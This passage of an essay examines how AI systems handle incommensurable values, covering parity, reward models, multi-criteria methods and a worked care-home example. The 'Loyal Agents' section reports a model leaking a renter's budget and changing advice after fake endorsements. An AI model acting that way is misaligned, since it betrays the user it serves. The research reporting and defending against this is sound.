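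Instead of using a single reward, a system could list every option that no other option matches or beats on all counts. Wang replies that the system still couldn't identify hard choices from this list. Preventing a genocide and eating a slice of cake could both be on it, because eating the cake is better on the single count of getting cake, yet the choice between them is easy.

The training data have the same gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers for AI training generally have to pick one and can't say the two are incomparable. Wang adds that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have talked themselves into it. The data look the same in all three cases.

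In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) agree with Ruth Chang that most things that seem incomparable can be compared, so a sophisticated robot needn't get stuck on hard choices. But they think a machine would have difficulty learning parity, which Chang adds to better, worse and equal as a fourth way for things to compare, because parity isn't transitive. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly more creative Michelangelo, yet the two Michelangelos are not on a par with each other. A system can store equality and betterness as one number per artist, but Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that the training data for parity would have to describe pairs, and a thousand artists make 499,500 pairs.

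### Ruth Chang's and Allan McCay's proposals

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang argues that machines which choose for us should recognise when options are on a par and then ask us. She allows a machine to flip a coin if it is uncertain, the options are incomparable, or the question is vague. She thinks parity is different because people can commit to one of the options and so give themselves a new reason for it. A machine can predict that commitment but can't make it for them.

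In a 2025 talk, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she also criticised using factual proxies for values, as when a hiring system looks for CVs that resemble those of current staff. She is now testing her approach to hard choices in a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law. In recruitment, the system would flag two candidates as on a par, and the hiring committee would then say which values mattered most.

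In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer suggested to Chang that AI would then go wrong only in hard cases. She compared this to letting well-meaning parents choose your career, city and spouse. Each choice might be reasonable, but you would end up living their version of your life.

The analogy is persuasive for careers and marriages but much less so for toothpaste. The same interview gives chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream as an example of parity, and it's hard to see what anyone loses by flipping a coin between them. Wang likewise thinks picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona is fine. Wang also complains that Chang doesn't say why AI must recognise hard choices when nobody demanded this of older software. Wang's own answer is that AI does more kinds of work with less supervision.

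In *Apples and oranges* (2025), the legal scholar Allan McCay argues that an inability to handle incommensurable values could slow the automation of legal work, where justice may conflict with efficiency. It could also leave otherwise brilliant systems merely "super-ish" and make them harder to align with human values. He suggests developing models that notice when a choice involves such values, and a kind of Turing test to measure how well they handle it.

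But judges have no common unit for justice and efficiency either, and they still decide cases. To show that the missing unit holds machines back in particular, researchers would have to compare machines' decisions with those of people facing the same conflict. McCay's test might do that, but it would be hard to mark because good judges disagree on these cases.

### Why a single score may be good enough

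A reward model scores answers, and one possible answer is that two options are on a par. If someone asks whether to become a lawyer or a musician, the highest-scoring answer might be that neither is better, followed by an account of how the two lives differ. So training with a single number doesn't stop a language model from describing a choice as hard. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to do this, but doubts that enough people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty to provide the training data. The objection to single scores applies more directly to systems that use them to rank actions, such as the route planner in a self-driving car.

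That car also shows why a single score can be useful. The car has to choose a path, and Wang concedes that handing every hard choice back to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the car's purpose. Its designers can use a weighted sum to make that choice without believing that the weights measure what safety and comfort are worth. Stipulated weights become more worrying when one system advises millions of people. If each person decided between law and music on their own, some would choose law and others music, but a model that scores law 0.01 higher and always recommends the top option would recommend law to all of them.

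Developers can also keep several rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) learns a reward with several dimensions from people's answers, including "incomparable", which existing methods usually discard. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post, argues against separate reward models for helpfulness and harmfulness because a 3 for one can't be meaningfully compared with a 2 for the other. It argues that people should instead judge whole answers by how much they benefit humanity. A commenter replied that developers would love to use that standard but don't have access to it.

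Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it act only if they all agree. The daughter's original weights put Beechfield ahead, 7.1 to 6.6. If she moved a tenth of the total weight from affordability to nearness, Ashgrove would lead, 7.0 to 6.8. An agent with both sets of weights would therefore report a hard choice. As the small-improvement argument requires, it would still do so if Beechfield cut its fees enough to raise its affordability mark from 8 to 8.5. If the mark rose to 10, Beechfield would lead under both sets.

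This also answers part of Laitinen and Sahlgren's worry, because the agent stores two numbers per home instead of a list of pairs. But somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable to include. If the range is too narrow, the agent will hardly ever classify a choice as hard, and if it is too wide, the daughter will have to make nearly every choice herself.

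## Remedies and what each one repairs

An agent that checks several sets of weights can still miss a good that none of them covers. Suppose the daughter asks an AI agent to compare three more care homes. It gives each home a mark out of 10 for price, with higher marks for lower fees, and another for its latest inspection. Visitors have also written letters about the homes, but the agent leaves these out of the score.

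| Home | Price | Inspection | Score with equal weights | Staff warmth, from the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | poor |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | excellent |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | good |

The agent picks A, where her father would have low fees but cold staff. Six remedies might help, but none repairs every kind of neglect.

| Remedy | What it mainly repairs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
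| Measure more things | Omission | People game the new measures |
| Keep the scores apart | Underweighting hidden by a total | Somebody still has to choose |
| Set floors | Underweighting, and pricing what people won't trade | The cut-offs are arbitrary |
| Use one format for everything | Underweighting caused by presentation | Detail disappears |
| Hand close choices back | Underweighting by the user's own standard | Too many questions defeat delegation |
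| Optimise less hard | Reactivity, and some omission | Discretion lets in bias |

### Measuring more things

Adding a row for warmth repairs the omission. If somebody reads the letters and gives A 2, B 9 and C 7 for warmth, then with equal weights on all three attributes the overall scores are 6.3, 8.0 and 6.7, so B wins. The family doesn't need to know the exact weight for warmth, because as long as price and inspection count equally, B wins whenever warmth carries more than an eighth of the total weight.

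Wendy Espeland suggests in Ossandón and colleagues that managers ask which important things they aren't measuring, and whether a survey could capture some of them. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), already tries to assess something like warmth. It rates care homes on whether they are safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, and its *Assessing quality and performance* gives the five ratings equal weight.

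But a new measure gives nursing homes something new to game. American homes have often used antipsychotic drugs to control residents with dementia, although the drugs increase these patients' risk of death. CMS began measuring the share of residents who received the drugs and included it in each home's star rating. The measure excluded residents with schizophrenia, which the drugs are meant to treat.

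Some homes responded by adding false diagnoses of schizophrenia. *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, describes a home whose reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff added diagnoses. At some homes, software alerted nurses to any resident who was on the drugs but lacked a schizophrenia diagnosis. Company officials told staff at two homes that any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and alcoholism, could justify the diagnosis.

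The false records also harmed residents. Some with dementia got care meant for schizophrenia, and staff sometimes blamed schizophrenia for symptoms of an infection. The inspector general used inspections of 40 homes that focused on this problem, so we can't estimate from the report how common it was. Fortune (2023) reported that the unsupported diagnoses were concentrated in relatively few homes in 2019, and that CMS planned to audit records and lower the ratings of homes with a pattern of false coding. The measure may have reduced drug use elsewhere, but policing it required separate work.

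The care homes in the example could game a warmth score more easily. Once they knew that agents read visitors' letters, they could ask their happiest families to write.

### Keeping the scores apart

The agent could also show the family every mark without adding them up. It could shorten the list by removing any home that is dominated, meaning that another home is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The remaining, undominated homes form the Pareto set.

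On price and inspection alone, A dominates B and C. It costs less than B and has the same inspection mark, and it beats C on both attributes. Once warmth counts, no home dominates another, so a list of undominated homes includes all three. An agent that removed dominated homes before reading the letters would have discarded B without using any weights.

Pareto sets also tend to grow as the list of attributes gets longer. If the attributes are unrelated and there are no ties, one of two homes will dominate the other half the time with two attributes, a quarter of the time with three, and about one time in 500 with ten.

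Separate scores still help people notice a weakness that a total would hide. Under CQC's rules, a care home can normally be "good" overall even if one of its five ratings is "requires improvement". Home A could be "good" overall but "requires improvement" on caring, and a family would learn this only because CQC also publishes the five ratings.

England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, has gone further and dropped its overall grade, after the suicide of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. Since November 2025, it has published colour-coded report cards with a grade for each area. According to School Atlas' *New Ofsted Inspection Judgements 2026*, the card reports safeguarding (children's safety) only as "Met" or "Not met".

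*More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* (Chantler-Hicks) reports early figures in which more schools were rated good or outstanding in most areas after the overall grade was scrapped. Schools may have improved, inspectors may have become more generous, or Ofsted may have inspected a different mix of schools.

As with the rival business-school rankings, separate scores leave the family to decide what matters most. Methods for making such decisions are called multi-criteria analysis. The next table applies four of these methods to the three homes, using the warmth marks of 2, 9 and 7.

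| Method | Instruction to the agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Count all three attributes equally | B |
| Lexicographic | Take the cheapest, and use the others only to break ties | A |
| Bounds | Take the cheapest with at least 5 for inspection and warmth | C |
| Reference point | Aim for 8 on everything, and keep the largest shortfall small | B |

Each home wins under at least one method, so choosing a method is a judgement about what matters. Weighted sums can also exclude a compromise. Suppose three other homes have marks for price and warmth of (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). None dominates another. But if the weights add up to 1, the middle home always scores 5 and one of the others always scores at least 5.5, so a weighted sum would never choose the middle one, even for a family that wanted a home that was tolerable on both counts.

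Few families could choose between these methods without help. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes an agent that turns ordinary requests into settings for these methods. In one example, a user wanted food deliveries to be both cheap and fast, and the agent found a plan that cost €9,000 and averaged 36 minutes. When the user asked for about 30 minutes, the agent offered 34 minutes for €25,000. The user found this too expensive and asked for something in between, and the agent offered 35 minutes for €14,000. The user had learned that saving the first minute cost €5,000 and saving the second cost another €11,000.

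In simulations, ParetoChat tended to need fewer attempts than established methods, but its results were less consistent in quality. In a trial on past courier orders, it sometimes got the user's preferences wrong. Ceyhan therefore recommends showing users the settings so that they can correct them.

### Setting floors

A floor of 6 for inspection removes C, however cheap or friendly it is. The safety cap on hospital stars was also a floor, but only for the top rating. People often choose by applying several floors in turn, a strategy that *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) made famous. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein give the example of someone looking for a flat who first rules out any with a commute of more than 30 minutes, then any that costs more than $1,500 a month, and so on.

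This saves effort, but the order can decide the outcome. Suppose the daughter requires at least 8 for price, 6 for inspection and 7 for warmth. If she starts with price, she drops B, then drops C for its inspection, and is left with A before she has considered warmth. If she starts with warmth, she drops A and then C, and is left with B. Applying all three minimums would rule out every home.

People may also set minimum requirements that exclude options they would accept. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, tested this with a planning agent and simulated travellers whose preferences were hidden from it. Each traveller made a request with strict cut-offs, such as restaurants rated at least 3.8. When the agent kept to the request, it produced an acceptable trip 12% of the time. After the researchers added one suitable trade-off, such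 as allowing a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30, this rose to 55%.

Removing the cut-offs altogether didn't help, since only 8% of the trips were then acceptable. The researchers kept only requests for which they could find a useful trade-off, so the 12% shows how much damage rigid cut-offs can do but not how often they do so. Twenty people judged some of these choices, and in every case with a genuine trade-off, most preferred the plan outside the request.

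Each simulated traveller also had one condition that nothing could offset, and floors suit such conditions. Floors also suit Raz's cases better than the other remedies do. A family can rule out any home with cold staff, whatever its fees, without putting a price on warmth. The Yavapai took much the same position on their land.

### Using one format for everything

The agent's first table gave numbers for two attributes and described warmth in words. In the promotion experiment, that combination led people to give loyalty too little weight. The agent could instead give warmth a number, or describe all three attributes in words, so that A becomes "cheap, well inspected, unfriendly".

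Either version loses information. The daughter can't tell from a warmth mark of 2 whether the staff are rude or just rushed, or from "cheap" and "fairly cheap" how much she would save. The agent could put the letters and the fees underneath, but she might then go back to comparing a number with words.

There is some evidence that fuller, more uniform descriptions help people who shop with an agent. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, simulated shoppers who knew only some of their own preferences. An agent talked to each shopper for up to five turns and then recommended five items, and the shopper succeeded by picking the right one. When the researchers replaced the agent's descriptions during the conversation with standard ones covering every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The new descriptions were more complete as well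 as more uniform, so the uniform format may not have caused the improvement.

### Handing close choices back

With C gone, A's score is one point higher than B's, which is equivalent to two marks on price. If each mark represents £50 a week, the family has to decide whether B's warmth is worth more than £100 a week. This is break-even analysis again, and a family that has read the letters can probably answer the question.

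Some people would find the question offensive. The agent could instead describe A and B, including their fees, and ask which one the family prefers. The family would still be making a trade-off, but they wouldn't have to state a price for kindness.

Showing the options also helps people who don't yet know what they want. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about their preferences for ten features of a sweater, and all of them needed an example or explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference 85% of the time. The simulated decision-makers in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) also often failed to say what mattered to them until they saw concrete proposals.

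Zhang and colleagues compared asking with showing, using the same model (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and the same limit on feedback from the simulated traveller for both approaches.

| What the agent did before planning | Trips the traveller would accept |
|---|---|
| Kept to the original request | 12% |
| Revised the request without consulting the traveller | 19% |
| Asked about preferences | 22% |
| Showed plans that broke the request, one at a time | 35% |

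Most of the improvement came from the first few plans, and acceptance levelled off after about four. So an agent may not need to ask much if it shows the right things. But people don't necessarily prefer this approach. Early in a conversation, participants in *When and How to Ask* (2026) mostly chose questions about attributes.

Current agents are often bad at asking shoppers what they want. In Saracay and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of them were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences, but the shopper picked the right item only 27.6% of the time when the model had to draw those preferences out. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for any type of product. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*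 (2025) found that models could uncover unstated preferences, but their success varied widely by task.

Training can make these conversations shorter and more useful. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with simulated users who discovered what they wanted by reacting to the model's suggestions. On writing and drawing tasks, the trained models' results were more than 10% better, and their conversations were up to 40% shorter. In a study with 75 people, the conversations were also more satisfying and efficient.

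Even good questions take up the user's attention. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage imagines a finance chief who clears 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight, mostly by approving them. The chief has technically made each decision but may not have thought about any of them. Schrage proposes that agents carry out most actions on their own and return only consequential conflicts to the user, though nobody has yet tested this design. By that standard, the agent should ask the daughter about A and B but choose her toothpaste without asking.

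### Keeping the family's answer private

Suppose the family tells the agent that B's warmth is worth an extra £150 a week. B already costs £100 a week more than A, but if it learned this, it could raise its fees by nearly £50 a week and still be chosen. An agent that draws out people's trade-offs therefore needs to keep that information from the other side.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent partly as one that doesn't reveal information others could exploit and doesn't let manipulative claims change its decisions. The researchers found that GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget during a negotiation and changed its financial advice in response to fake endorsements.

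They then trained smaller models to be more loyal. For the first part of the training, another AI model played the opposing party and tried to work out the user's secrets from the agent's replies. The agent's reward was

R = U − 0.5·L

where U is how well it did the user's task and L is the share of the secrets that the other side could recover, with more serious secrets counting for more. An agent that did the task perfectly but leaked half the secrets would earn 0.75. For the second part, the agent had to make the right choice despite misleading material, and earned more if it based its reasons on trustworthy evidence.

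| Model | Secrets leaked | Right choice despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 37.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 5.6% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 87.9% |

Llama also became slightly better at the user's tasks, so the reduction in leaks didn't come simply from refusing to help. More than four fifths of that reduction remained when a different model played the opponent.

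This training should make agents harder for sellers to manipulate, which addresses part of the reactivity problem, but it doesn't address omission. These tests define the right choice as the one the authorised evidence supports, so an agent with only the price and inspection marks could be perfectly loyal and still choose A.

### Optimising less hard

The agent could also keep every home that scores within one point of the best, then use the letters to choose among them. A and B would stay in, C would drop out, and the agent would choose B. Warmth would affect the choice even though it has no score, and a home would have less reason to cut its staff's lunch breaks to gain another half point.

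The family may give up as much as a point of measured value and gain nothing in return. The letters might come from a few unusually grateful or articulate visitors, and an agent that reads them may itself be biased. Institutions face the same trade-off whenever they replace a score with judgement.

CQC is about to make that change. *Our initial response to our public consultation*, published in March 2026, says CQC will stop using numerical scores to reach its ratings. Inspectors will instead judge each of the five questions as a whole, guided by descriptions of what each rating looks like. About 80% of respondents supported the proposed changes to inspections and ratings, but some stressed that inspectors would need clear guidance and training to judge consistently. CQC has promised both, along with stronger quality checks.

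Espeland is hopeful about discretion in academic careers, where departments read a candidate's work and ask outside experts for letters. She would also like to limit how far judges can be from the work, though she doubts that distant managers would give up their power. For the care homes, this favours the daughter's own visit over anyone's summary of the letters. But Espeland admits that people sometimes decide they like a job candidate and then look for a good argument for their choice. Sauder adds that departments use numbers to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

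In the studies of formulas and experts, the experts had discretion and usually did no better than the formula, which is another reason for caution. A narrow band limits the damage a biased reader of the letters can do, because the reader can choose only A or B. Written reasons help less if people come up with them after deciding. CQC's inspectors have to record why they depart from its current rules for combining ratings, but a plausible reason doesn't show that they would have treated another home the same way. CQC could test consistency by having two inspectors rate the same homes separately and checking how often they agree.
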